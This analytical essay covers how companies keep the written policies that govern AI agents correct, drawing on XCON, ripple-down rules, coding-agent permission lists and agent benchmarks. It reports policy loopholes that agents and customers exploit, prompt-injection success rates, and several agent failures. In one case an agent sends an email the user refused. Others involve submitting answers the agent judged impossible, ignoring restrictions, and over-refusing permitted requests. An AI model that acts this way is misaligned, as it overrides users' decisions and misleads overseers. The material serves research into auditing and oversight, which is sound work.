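Under a general anti-avoidance rule, a taxpayer can follow every specific tax rule and still not know what she owes, because an official may later decide that she went against their purpose. Britain made its version narrow partly to limit this uncertainty. Under the Finance Act 2013, it applies only to arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action, and officials must seek an independent panel's opinion before they use it.

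An airline would face the same trade-off. Suppose a passenger with travel insurance falls ill, cancels her basic economy ticket as the policy allows, and asks to buy a seat for the following week. The result looks the same as the cancel-and-rebook workaround, so an agent told to block any path to a modification might refuse to sell her the ticket. Anthropic reports that its new wording stopped the workarounds, but not whether the model also began to refuse legitimate requests. A company can test this with pairs of requests that would end in the same booking, one from a passenger evading the rule and the other from a passenger entitled to the result. If the agent refuses both, the new clause stops the workaround but also blocks legitimate purchases.

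A statement of intent also depends on the rule's writers having had one. It works for a ban on changing flights, because the airline can decide what it wants. It offers little help with a case like Hart's toy car, where the rule's writers had never decided whether the rule should cover it.

### Attackers and auditors

The ability that let Claude find the upgrade route can also help the airline find it first. Choi and colleagues cite *Shelter Check*, a 2022 article about using AI to find tax minimisation strategies proactively. A government could run such a search on a draft bill. Cao's audit applies a modest version of this search to company policies.

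It isn't obvious whether searching the rules for loopholes helps the airline or an attacker more. Suppose a policy has 15 exploitable gaps and the airline's audit finds and closes each one with 90 percent probability. On average, 1.5 gaps remain. If an attacker has an even chance of finding each remaining gap, he has a 54 percent chance of finding at least one. If the audit catches 99 percent of gaps, his chance drops to 7 percent. Against a determined searcher, most of the audit's benefit comes from closing the last few gaps.

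That calculation assumes that the attacker searches differently from the auditor. If both use the same model in much the same way, the attacker will tend to miss most of the gaps that the auditor missed. If he has only a 10 percent chance of finding each remaining gap, his overall chance after the 90 percent audit falls to 14 percent. A shared method therefore helps an auditor who goes first a lot, until a better model comes out. An airline that audited its rules with last year's model may be vulnerable to anyone with this year's, so it has to repeat the search whenever its customers get access to a stronger model.

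The auditor can also read the code behind the tools and run thousands of trials on a copy of the system without buying a ticket, and any clause she fixes is fixed for every customer. Attackers outside the company have to test their ideas on the live agent, where logged-in accounts leave a record, but there may be many attackers, and each can keep trying.

Attacks on the models themselves suggest how much repeated attempts help. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. According to thezvi, a single attempt worked against Claude Opus 4.5 about 4.7 percent of the time. trilogyai, in *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*, puts the success rate for ten different attempts at about a third, close to the 38 percent that ten independent attempts would give. In a separate test where the model operated a computer, however, attackers consistently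 failed even with 200 attempts. These attacks trick the model instead of exploiting the wording of a policy, so their success rates do not apply to loopholes, but repeated attempts probably have a similar effect.

Cao's results slightly favour auditing the text of the rules. The audit had already listed all five gaps that affected the agents' runs. If that held for other policies, a careful reading of the rules would reveal most of the gaps that agents later encounter. But the test was not blind, because Anthropic had described both ways around the basic economy rule ten months before Cao's paper appeared. The agents were also trying to serve passengers, not to cheat the airline.

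A fairer test would pit the two sides against each other. One team would audit a policy and its tools on a fixed budget and repair what it finds. A second team would then attack the repaired system with the same model and budget, earning a reward for every dollar it extracts. The organisers would record both the losses and the honest requests that the system wrongly refuses, since the auditors could prevent all losses by forbidding everything. They would then repeat the contest with a stronger model on both sides. Losses that shrink as the models improve would show that better search favours the people who write rules over those who exploit them, and growing losses would show the opposite.

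A company that already runs an agent can collect similar evidence by recording, for each gap it learns about, whether its auditors or its customers found it first and how much money it lost before the repair. It has good reason to keep relying on written rules if its auditors find most gaps before anyone uses them, but less reason if it usually learns of them from its refund totals, because its customers then understand the policy better than it does.

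## Keeping a large rule base correct over time

Whenever an auditor or a customer finds a gap, someone has to write a new clause and check it against the old ones. This might take an afternoon for a policy of a few pages, but it is a permanent job for one with thousands of clauses. Companies learned how big that job is in the 1980s, when they built expert systems, which are programs that do specialist work by applying rules drawn from human experts.

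### The rules that configured Digital's computers

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of their computers, so most of its machines were one of a kind. A VAX-11 computer typically had about 90 components, and someone had to work out whether each order was complete and where every board, cabinet and cable should go. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that three attempts to automate this with ordinary programming failed. The fourth attempt began in December 1978 with John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon University and produced a rule-based program called R1, later known as XCON.

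One of the sample rules that McDermott (1980), in *R1*, prints is about massbuses, the channels that connect disk and tape drives to the computer. Slightly simplified, the program assigns a disk drive to a massbus if:

- the current subtask is distributing devices among the massbuses;
- the drive has a single port and no massbus yet;
- no dual-port drives are still waiting;
- the program knows how many devices each massbus should support;
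- the massbus already has a disk drive and should take more;
- the program knows which cable the connection needs.

Programmers could handle an exception by adding a rule with extra conditions, without editing any existing rule. This worked because, when two rules applied and one had all the other's conditions plus more, the program used the more specific one.

The table shows how the rule count changed. The figures up to 1980 come from McDermott, in *The Formative Years*.

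| Date | Rules | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Special situations and more types of component |
| June 1980 | 500 | Complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | 850 | New abilities and missing knowledge |
| 1986 | 3,500 | More computer families and further refinements |
| Later | Up to 6,000, by some estimates | Continued growth |

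When the prototype could handle simple orders, McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. It actually had about a third, because special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

The program then made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, on a test of 50 orders, and Digital began using it in January 1980. From May to December, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five groups. Only two groups involved wrong or missing rules, so the rules were at fault in roughly 16 percent of orders. The other three covered faulty component data, faulty input and mistaken complaints. McDermott attributed the program's errors to its having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, which is the missing mass problem again.

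New exceptions account for only part of the growth. Of the 350 rules that the developers added in the second half of 1980, about 100 supplied missing knowledge, while the other 250 gave the program new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in the customer's room. Bobrow and colleagues report that, over the whole period to 1986, about half of the added rules refined what the program already did and the other half covered new types of computer or new tasks. A company that gives its agent new kinds of work will therefore need more rules even if no unexpected cases arise.

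By December 1980 Digital had 12 people working on the program, five of whom maintained the rules. A new maintainer needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. By 1986 the effort had passed 50 person-years, or roughly one working week for each rule added, though that total includes other work, such as speeding up the program.

Rules also went out of date. Digital estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the program's product knowledge changed each year, according to *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993). If the same share of 6,000 rules changed, maintainers would have had to revise at least 2,400 a year, or about ten every working day. Wright and colleagues built a similar system at AT&T and found that some of its products changed almost as fast.

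XCON was still a success. It handled more than 97 percent of VAX-11 orders by 1986, and Bobrow and colleagues judged its maintenance costly but well worth the money. XCON is stronger evidence that large rule bases are expensive to maintain than that they must fail.

Keeping the program manageable took more than one redesign. McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon rewrote it in 1980 and eliminated about 150 rules by removing duplicates, finding generalisations and simplifying the strategy. The rewrite took four person-months, longer than building the prototype. McDermott concluded that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to leave a convoluted rule base, and he expected more rewrites to follow. By the late 1980s, the product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain. Digital developed a new rule language, RIME, to make changes easier, and the team split the rules into modules so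 that each maintainer could specialise.

### Why each new rule costs more than the last

Compton, Ramadan and colleagues report in *A trade-off between domain knowledge and problem-solving method* that, in practice, adding a rule always affected how the rest of the system performed. This effect is easy to miss because rules look independent on the page.

Suppose the airline bars changes to basic economy tickets. It later adds an exception that lets any passenger change flights if the airline has moved the departure by more than three hours. A year after that, it bars all flight changes within an hour of the scheduled departure. Forty minutes before take-off, the airline postpones a flight by four hours, and a passenger asks to switch. The exception allows the change, but the later rule forbids it if "scheduled departure" means the original time. The person who wrote the later rule was thinking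 about latecomers and had no particular reason to reread the exception for schedule changes.

A rule base with *n* rules contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could interact like this, which is 499,500 for 1,000 rules and about 50 million for 10,000. Each new rule forms a pair with every existing one, so adding a rule to a base of 10,000 creates 10,000 new pairs. Most pairs are harmless, since a rule about pets and a rule about seat upgrades seldom bear on the same decision, but someone has to know which ones matter. Checking pairs may also not be enough, because the basic economy workaround used three rules, and 1,000 rules contain about 166 million sets of three.

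Modular design reduces the number of pairs to check. If the airline divides 1,000 rules into 20 modules of 50, each module contains 1,225 pairs, for a total of 24,500. That is about a twentieth of the original number, but the remaining pairs can be skipped only if rules in different modules don't affect each other. XCON's early rules were divided into groups, each active only during its own subtask, but the groups shared a description of the computer built so far. One group's placement of the boxes affected the length of a cable path, and another group required that length before it could place a board.

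The airline has the same problem if it puts cabin changes in one module and flight changes in another. A cabin change alters the ticket's fare class, and the flight-change rules depend on the fare class. An auditor who checked each module separately would miss the upgrade route. The airline therefore needs a list of the facts that more than one module uses, and when it changes a rule that sets one of those facts, it should check every module that depends on that fact.

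Cyc was the most ambitious attempt to write rules by hand. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give computers common sense, and over decades its staff entered millions of statements about everyday life. They divided these into contexts called microtheories. Statements had to be consistent within a context but could contradict those in another, so one context could include the statement that vampires exist and another the statement that they don't. This made consistency easier to maintain, but the program had to pick the right context for each question. Cyc had some commercial uses but did not achieve the general common sense Lenat wanted.

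A more modest approach, ripple-down rules, limits where each exception can apply. When the system gives a wrong answer, the expert adds a correction that the software checks only after following the same sequence of rules that produced the mistake. The software also stores the case that prompted each rule. If a new rule would change the correct answer to a stored case, the expert must add a condition that distinguishes the new case from the stored one. Compton and colleagues report that a pathologist used this method to add about 2,400 rules to a system for interpreting laboratory results, taking about three minutes for each. The system was in routine use for four years and covered about a quarter of its hospital's chemical pathology.

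Three minutes per rule is far less than XCON's week, but the comparison is unfair to XCON because its figure covers the whole project and its rules had to work together to produce one design, while the pathology system only had to choose an interpretation. The method also relies on old answers staying correct. If the airline raises its delay compensation from $50 to $75, every stored case that expects $50 becomes wrong on the same day, and the amount may appear in many branches of the tree. For a company whose policies change often, we think the stored cases are more valuable than the tree, but someone has to keep both up to date.

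### Permission lists for coding agents

Many people now maintain a small norm base without thinking of it as one. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a programmer's computer. In its manual mode, it asks before running a command that no rule covers, and the programmer can write an allow-rule that lets matching commands run without a prompt. Like XCON's early rules, these lists of allow-rules grow one interruption at a time.

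By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed any command starting with the name of a language interpreter, such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as broad, because a Python program can delete files, read passwords or send data to a stranger. The announcement doesn't specify whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those who had written a rule, so the share of users with such broad permissions was either about 48 percent or about 24 percent.

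XCON's rules became too intricate, but these lists tend to become too broad to restrict anything. A careful user would have to permit each program separately and revise the list whenever a project changed, while one broad rule permanently stops the interruptions. The figures show that a norm base can decay because its owner finds upkeep too tedious. They don't show how many users are in danger, since some may run the agent in a sandbox where it can do little harm.

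Anthropic responded by relying less on the lists. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default on several plans. In this mode, a separate model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Narrow allow-rules still apply before this review, but the software sets aside any rule broad enough to let arbitrary code run, because it would let commands skip the review.

### Language models as maintainers

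Defenders of written rules can reply that XCON's costs date from a time when people had to find every conflict by hand. A language model can compare a new clause with 10,000 old ones overnight. If each comparison costs a cent, the check costs $100, far less than a week of an expert's time. But if the model wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless pairs, someone has to read about 100 false alarms for every new clause. The model also has to repair the rule correctly when it finds a real conflict.

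*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could revise its own reading of a faulty policy. The system leaves the written policy unchanged and keeps separate notes on what each tool may do and under what conditions. After each task, a second model compares the record of the agent's actions with feedback from a developer, then adds a note, revises one or leaves the notes as they are.

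The researchers used airline and retail tasks whose answer key contradicted the written policy. The tasks came from τ-bench, the family of benchmarks that includes τ²-bench. The researchers treated the key as the company's real requirement and wrote three variations on each task, 30 in all, to see whether a lesson from the original task carried over. The table shows success on these variations.

| Policy and model | One attempt, without PolicyBank | One attempt, with it | All four attempts, without | All four attempts, with |
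|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 74% | 0% | 48% |
| Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 72% | 9% | 40% |
| Retail, Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 83% | 0% | 55% |
| Retail, Claude Opus 4.5 | 47% | 78% | 22% | 67% |

Performance on the original tasks rose slightly, so the new notes did little visible damage there. With clarifications written by people, Gemini succeeded on 90 percent of single attempts at airline tasks, and on all four attempts 87 percent of the time. PolicyBank closed 82 percent of the gap to human clarifications on single attempts, but only 55 percent on succeeding all four times, which matters more with a customer who keeps trying.

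Most of the benefit depended on a person explaining what the agent should have done. With only a pass or fail signal, Gemini succeeded on 31 percent of single attempts and never got all four attempts right. The model found and reworded the faulty clause for the developer, who still had to notice the mistake and know the right answer.

One repair also caused a new error. The airline's policy allowed insured passengers a refund if they cancelled for health or weather reasons, while the answer key also accepted other reasons. After feedback on one such case, PolicyBank broadened its note so much that the agent later allowed a voluntary cancellation it should have refused. After more feedback, PolicyBank distinguished unforeseen reasons from voluntary ones. Even that distinction is hard to apply, because in one test variation the expected outcome is a refund for a passenger who cites a "change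 of plans".

Other researchers have treated these contradictions as mistakes in the benchmark. A system that learns from feedback will learn a wrong correction as readily as a right one, so a developer who misremembers the refund policy can in effect change it. The test was also short, with each variation coming right after the task where the system learned the lesson, so the results don't show whether the notes would stay coherent after thousands of corrections from different people.

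A company could instead regenerate its software checks whenever the policy changes, so patches would not build up in the code. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that converts a written policy into such checks. A language model extracts candidate rules from the policy, then ordinary software tests whether each rule could work with the company's tools. The system repaired or rejected 37 percent of the candidates for the τ²-bench airline policy and 13 percent for the retail policy.

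Some of the faults would have stopped the agent from working at all. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users. Another rule required confirmation for eight tools that only look things up, so a passenger would have had to approve a check of her flight's status. A larger model made some of the same kinds of error.

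With the repaired rules, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. These figures are for a small open model, and stronger agents would probably break fewer rules to begin with. The airline agent also made only a third as many data-changing calls, but it completed its tasks more consistently. Yu and colleagues also check the rules against old transcripts to find rules that block legitimate work. During development, this caught a rule that would have refused 95.9 percent of one tool's calls in successful runs.

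These tests can show that a rule works with the tools, but not that it matches the policy. On another benchmark, an attack succeeded because a generated rule was weaker than the clause it came from. Nested exceptions make this kind of error more likely. For example, basic economy passengers cannot change flights unless the airline cancels the flight, and even then they cannot if they have accepted a voucher. A model that misses the voucher exception will produce a rule that looks reasonable and handles most passengers correctly.

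*From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces NormBench, which tests whether models can identify which clause overrides which and present the result as a tree. It contains 2,290 provisions from Chinese laws and policies, US tax law, European data protection law and corporate policies. Models performed much worse as exceptions became more deeply nested, even when the texts were of similar length. They often found the right words but attached them to the wrong part of the rule. The models tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

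The finding matters for maintenance because the easiest way to patch a policy is to add another "unless", and each addition can push the policy towards the form that models read worst. Chen and colleagues found that having a model write out the tree first helped in cases where an exception decides the outcome, though overall results were mixed. Ripple-down rules are also nested exceptions, but software follows their branches mechanically, so no model has to work out the structure from prose. Deep nesting therefore seems safer in code than in instructions to an agent.

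### How decay shows

Contradictory patches are the easiest sign to spot, such as the two revised τ³-bench tasks that seemed to give opposite answers under one clause. Another sign is a rule that nobody can explain. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing infections, checked a rule's conditions in the order they were written, so its developers put the most important first. The rule base didn't record this reason, so a maintainer could have alphabetized the conditions without knowing that this would change which questions the program asked first. A note beside each rule giving its purpose, its owner and the case that prompted it would prevent much of this.

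Repairs that break other cases are the most serious sign. To measure them, a company can store past cases with their approved answers, rerun them after every change and count how many correct answers become wrong. If each repair introduces *r* new faults on average, and each new fault needs its own repair, removing one fault takes an average of 1/(1 − *r*) repairs. That is 1.25 repairs at *r* = 0.2, two at 0.5 and ten at 0.9. At 1 or above, the repairs never end and the company has to rewrite the rules, but a rising *r* is a good reason to rewrite them well before that point.

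The company must also decide which exceptions to write clauses for. At the hypothetical airline, with a moderate tail (*a* = 0.5), a year of cases would contain about 38,000 kinds of exception. Writing a clause for each would produce a rule base six times the size of XCON at its largest, with about 730 million pairs of clauses. Half of those clauses would each be based on a single case out of 36.5 million. General rules could replace some of them, as in XCON's rewrite, but the airline would do better to leave most of the rest unwritten, which means its agent has to recognise those cases when they arrive.

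## Detecting a case the rules do not cover

An agent can hand over a case or fall back on caution only if something first registers that its rules have failed. They can fail in several ways:

- The input is unfamiliar. A passenger asks to bring a household robot into the cabin, and nothing like it appears in the airline's log.
- The input is familiar, but the rules give no answer or conflicting ones. A passenger wants to switch flights after a late postponement, which one clause allows and another forbids.
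- The input is familiar and a rule clearly applies, but the result is wrong, as with the torn shirt.

Software can fairly easily look for unfamiliar inputs by comparing each request with the log. But this comparison would flag the first lilac shirt, which the policy handles well, and miss the torn shirt, because that request looks like thousands of other returns.

Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) precisely define missing and conflicting rules in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, a study of the standards for 5G mobile networks. For each state a device can be in and each message that can reach it, they count the next states that the standard allows. A count of zero is a gap, which needs a new rule, and a count of two or more is a conflict, which needs a tighter rule. Gaps are hard to find because the text contains no word or phrase to search for, so someone has to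 think of the particular combination of state and message.

By this count, the torn shirt case is well specified, because the policy allows exactly one outcome. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a simple case from experiments on how people apply rules. A household bans shoes to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule without dirtying the floor, while a barefoot guest with filthy feet obeys the rule and leaves marks. In a more serious case from *Blind Refusal* (2026), a staff member uses an emergency-only exit during a fire drill because the accessible route for a wheelchair user is blocked.

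Cases like these are the hardest to detect because nothing in the rules indicates a problem. To notice one, the agent needs some idea of the right result that doesn't come from the rule. In one of the shop tests by Choi and colleagues, a customer whose office chair arrived broken wants the same model again. An agent that reads the policy as allowing exchanges only for a different version of a product will refuse, and will notice a problem only if it asks what exchanges are for. But an agent that checks every verdict against its own sense of what is reasonable relies on its judgment as much as on the rules.

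### Using disagreement between models before deployment

If several capable models read the same rules and reach different verdicts on a case, the rules may well not determine the verdict. A company can use such disagreements to find gaps before customers do.

The largest test of the idea is by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They started from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", and had models write requests that set two of them against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered over 300,000 distinct scenarios, and another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it). They measured disagreement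 by the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification, which describes how its models should behave. Three judge models voted on each answer. In the table, an answer fails if most judges found it non-compliant or could not tell.

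| 1,000 scenarios drawn from | All five pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| Those that divided all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| Those that divided the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because five failures at once suggest a fault in the specification. When answers vary more, at least one is more likely to fail, but if the specification were clear, at least one should usually be acceptable too. All five models failed about five times as often where the OpenAI models disagreed as in the whole set. In a finer comparison, the rate rose from 0.7 percent of scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7 percent of those with the most, a factor of more than 13.

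Even in the most divisive group, at least one answer passed about 90 percent of the time. Disagreement therefore helps a company decide which cases its staff should read first, but doesn't prove that a rule is faulty. The judges also disagreed with each other, with a kappa of only 0.42 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). When a single judge's objection counted as a failure, the 9.7 percent rose to 49.4 percent. Because the scenarios were designed to be difficult, these percentages don't predict how often a specification fails in ordinary use.

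In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026) used the method at Cisco to repair rules that define categories of harmful conversation, such as harassment. Models from different vendors classify the same conversations, an AI system traces each disagreement to a passage in the definition and drafts a change, and a person accepts or rejects it. The harassment definition is now over 300 lines long. With definitions a paragraph long, pairs of models disagreed on 2 to 66 conversations per 1,000. With the long versions, the stronger models disagreed on fewer than three per 1,000, though a small, cheap model still disagreed far more often. A company that tests its rules on a strong model and then deploys a cheap one could be misled by the test results.

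### What the models all miss

A search for disagreement between models misses the cases that all of them get wrong, so these cases remain even after every disagreement is repaired. Zhang and colleagues found one when all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers read OpenAI's specification as requiring the models to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion, so they counted every refusal as a violation.

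Models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

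Suppose a model misjudges 10 percent of cases and an equally accurate second model checks it. If their errors are independent, the second model will be right in 90 percent of the cases the first gets wrong, and their disagreement will expose those mistakes. If the second model also gets half of those cases wrong, disagreement will expose only 50 percent of the mistakes. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that agreement is weak evidence of a correct answer, while disagreement is strong evidence that a case is worth reviewing.

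This kind of test would probably miss the torn shirt case. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues tested mostly refused the return, so a panel of them would largely have agreed on an answer that most people rejected. Adding people to the panel would help, at least for a sample of ordinary cases.

Models can also search the rules for gaps, as in Cao's clause-by-clause audit. Dang and colleagues gave a model structured questions about each procedure in a standard, such as whether any rule applies to a message and whether a reply must eventually follow. Experts accepted 185 of the 197 problems it found, and 60 of them made two independently written systems behave differently. In one case, a valid command with one out-of-date session number closed one session on the first system but cut the phone's whole connection on the second. When a frontier model searched without the structured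 questions, fewer than half of its findings survived inspection. In about a third, it mistook deliberate flexibility in the standard for a fault.

*No Attack Required* (2026) tested the written instructions that agents follow for particular skills and found that many defects appeared only when an agent ran, so reading the rules is not enough to find them. Agents that faced contradictory rules broke one of them without reasoning about the conflict or mentioning it. In one run, an agent asked for permission to send an email and the user refused, but the agent sent it anyway, on the grounds that the user had already confirmed by supplying the details.

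### Confidence thresholds

Once the agent is at work, the simplest detector is a confidence score. The agent acts if its confidence in a decision is at least some threshold and otherwise defers. *GLiDE* (2026) gives the two standard measures of such a policy:

coverage = (cases the agent acts on) ÷ (all cases)

selective risk = (cases it acts on and gets wrong) ÷ (cases it acts on)

If the airline's agent acts on 95,000 of its 100,000 cases and gets 475 of those wrong, its coverage is 95 percent and its selective risk is 0.5 percent. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and should lower the risk, but only if the agent tends to be less confident when it is wrong. The right threshold also depends on what it costs to hand a case over.

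*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) reviews evidence that models often overstate their confidence in words, and that their raw confidence scores become unreliable on questions from a new subject area, which is a serious weakness in a detector of new cases. Conformal abstention, a statistical technique, can limit the share of cases the system answers wrongly, but like the Good–Turing estimate, it assumes that future cases resemble past ones. The limit is also a share of all cases, not just of those the agent acts on. If at most 1 percent of all cases may end in a wrong action and the agent acts on only a tenth of them, up to 10 percent of its actions could be wrong.

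Confidence is little help with the torn shirt either, because an agent can be sure that the policy forbids the return and be right. The company would have to ask the agent for a second score that estimates how likely the customer and the people who wrote the policy are to accept the result.

A developer can instead train a model to answer "I don't know", but the model may do so too often. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing two values, and the models did so in 48 to 100 percent of comparisons. Those answers may be reasonable for abstract values, but an airline could not use an agent that answered questions about seat changes that way.

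### Finding the rule that decides the case

A more direct method has the agent identify the rule its next action depends on, and flags the case if the agent can't find one. *Verify by Doing* (2026) includes a written procedure of this sort, in which the agent states exactly what it is about to do, looks for the rule or exception that governs it, and checks that rule's scope, version and exceptions. If the sources don't settle whether an exception applies, the agent must treat the question as open rather than invent a permission or a prohibition.

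For the postponed flight, the agent would find the two conflicting clauses and raise a flag. For the household robot, it might find only a clause on hand luggage and have to decide whether a robot counts. In principle, the method handles missing and conflicting rules well, but it would not flag the torn shirt, because it would find a rule that clearly matches.

It also relies on the agent reading each rule the same way every time. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) compared how models judged the rules in OpenAI's specification one at a time and as part of the full set. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly for 65 to 79 percent of the rules, and the models were generally more lenient when they saw the full set. Checking rules separately avoids this, but would miss problems that arise only from several rules together, such as the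 basic economy workaround. A cautious company could check both ways and flag any case where the verdicts differ.

### Whether agents know when to ask

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), the best-known test of whether agents notice gaps, uses 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, annotators removed, made vague or contradicted three to five pieces of information that the agent needed. In one task, the agent must count "quick pit stops" in motor races without a definition of "quick". Most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. The agent can question a simulated colleague, who gives the missing information only if a question targets one of the gaps.

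With full information, the models completed 75 to 89 percent of tasks in at least one of three attempts. If they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they completed 4 to 24 percent.

| Model | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 18% | 56% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 53% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 39% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 40% | 24% |

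Completion is so low partly because a task counts as complete only if the agent resolves every gap in it. The GPT models usually missed the gaps and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that a task was impossible but submitted an answer anyway, so noticing a gap doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it.

Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller open model, by rewarding it with 0.3 points for each question that identified a gap, deducting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps it found. On tasks outside the training set, the trained model found more gaps, asked fewer pointless questions and completed more work. A version trained only on database tasks also improved at programming, and one trained only on programming improved at database tasks. This suggests that the model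 learned something general about recognizing when it lacked information.

Newer models do far better. As of early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard lists Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7 percent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra at 65.3. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38.3 percent there and 24 in the paper, so the two sets of scores may not be strictly comparable, but the difference is small next to the overall rise. The argument that agents cannot tell when to ask no longer holds for this kind of gap.

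Every gap in HiL-Bench stops the agent from getting the task right, and the benchmark's instructions mention that a colleague is available. A missing prohibition doesn't stop the agent from completing the task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 tasks with different parts of the instructions left out, in 20,160 runs. Without the goal, completion fell from 77 to 14 percent, and many agents stopped to ask. Without the restrictions, such as a ban on opening certain files, agents still completed 77.5 percent of tasks, but the share of runs that respected the restrictions fell from 98.7 to 4.7 percent. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions agents did ask would have raised that share only to 9.4 percent.

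The comparison is harsh, because nobody can reliably follow a rule they have never seen. But it shows that a missing restriction rarely makes an agent hesitate. One of the models, GLM-5.3, completes 58 percent of HiL-Bench tasks, yet when Huang and colleagues left out the limits, it never finished a task within them. An airline that leaves a prohibition out of its policy should expect its agent to go ahead with the action.

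*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks, one of which the agent should carry out and one of which it should decline or query. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both halves right in 59.5 percent of pairs, and 13 scored below 50 percent. Some agents noticed the problem only after an irreversible step, such as cancelling a flight before discovering that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A detector therefore has to run before each irreversible step, not just when the agent reviews its work.

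### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if uncovered cases are rare. If 1 percent of the airline's 100,000 daily cases were uncovered, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest would raise 900 correct alarms and 4,950 false ones each day.

| | Uncovered | Covered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
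| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 15 percent of the flags are correct, because covered cases outnumber uncovered ones 99 to 1. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent. Narrowing the operating domain lowers the proportion of correct flags. In the smaller domain described earlier, with 80 uncovered cases among 80,000, the same detector would raise 4,068 flags, of which about 72, or one in 57, would be correct.

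These rates may be optimistic. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to ask for clarification. The agent asked about 85.6 percent of vague instructions, and its decisions on whether to ask were correct about 84 percent of the time overall. If it asked needlessly about one in six clear requests, the airline would get 16,500 false alarms a day, and fewer than one in 20 flags would be correct.

A second check on the flagged cases can remove most of the false flags. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its mistakes are independent, it will confirm 810 of the 900 correct flags and only about 250 of the 4,950 false ones, so 77 percent of the remaining flags will be right. However, the number of missed cases will rise from 100 to 190, and the benefit will be smaller if the two checks use models that tend to make the same mistakes.

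A detector can also catch 90 percent of uncovered cases while missing every case of one kind. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 uncovered cases resemble the torn shirt, in which a rule clearly applies but gives a bad result, and that in the other 900 the rules are missing or conflict. A detector that catches all 900 but none of the 100 will still score 90 percent. A buyer should therefore ask for a separate catch rate for cases like the torn shirt.

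Checking that rate on live cases is slow. The 100 missed cases lie among 94,150 that the detector passed, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of those at random will find about one. The airline can learn more by mixing in test cases that it knows the rules do not cover, though these will only include problems that somebody has thought of.

### Gaps in the detector

A critic can object that "flag any case that the rules don't cover" is itself a rule, and someone must decide what counts as covered. That rule will have gaps too, and so will any rule for noticing them. Hart made a similar point about the canons that courts use to interpret statutes. He thought they could reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because they are also general rules.

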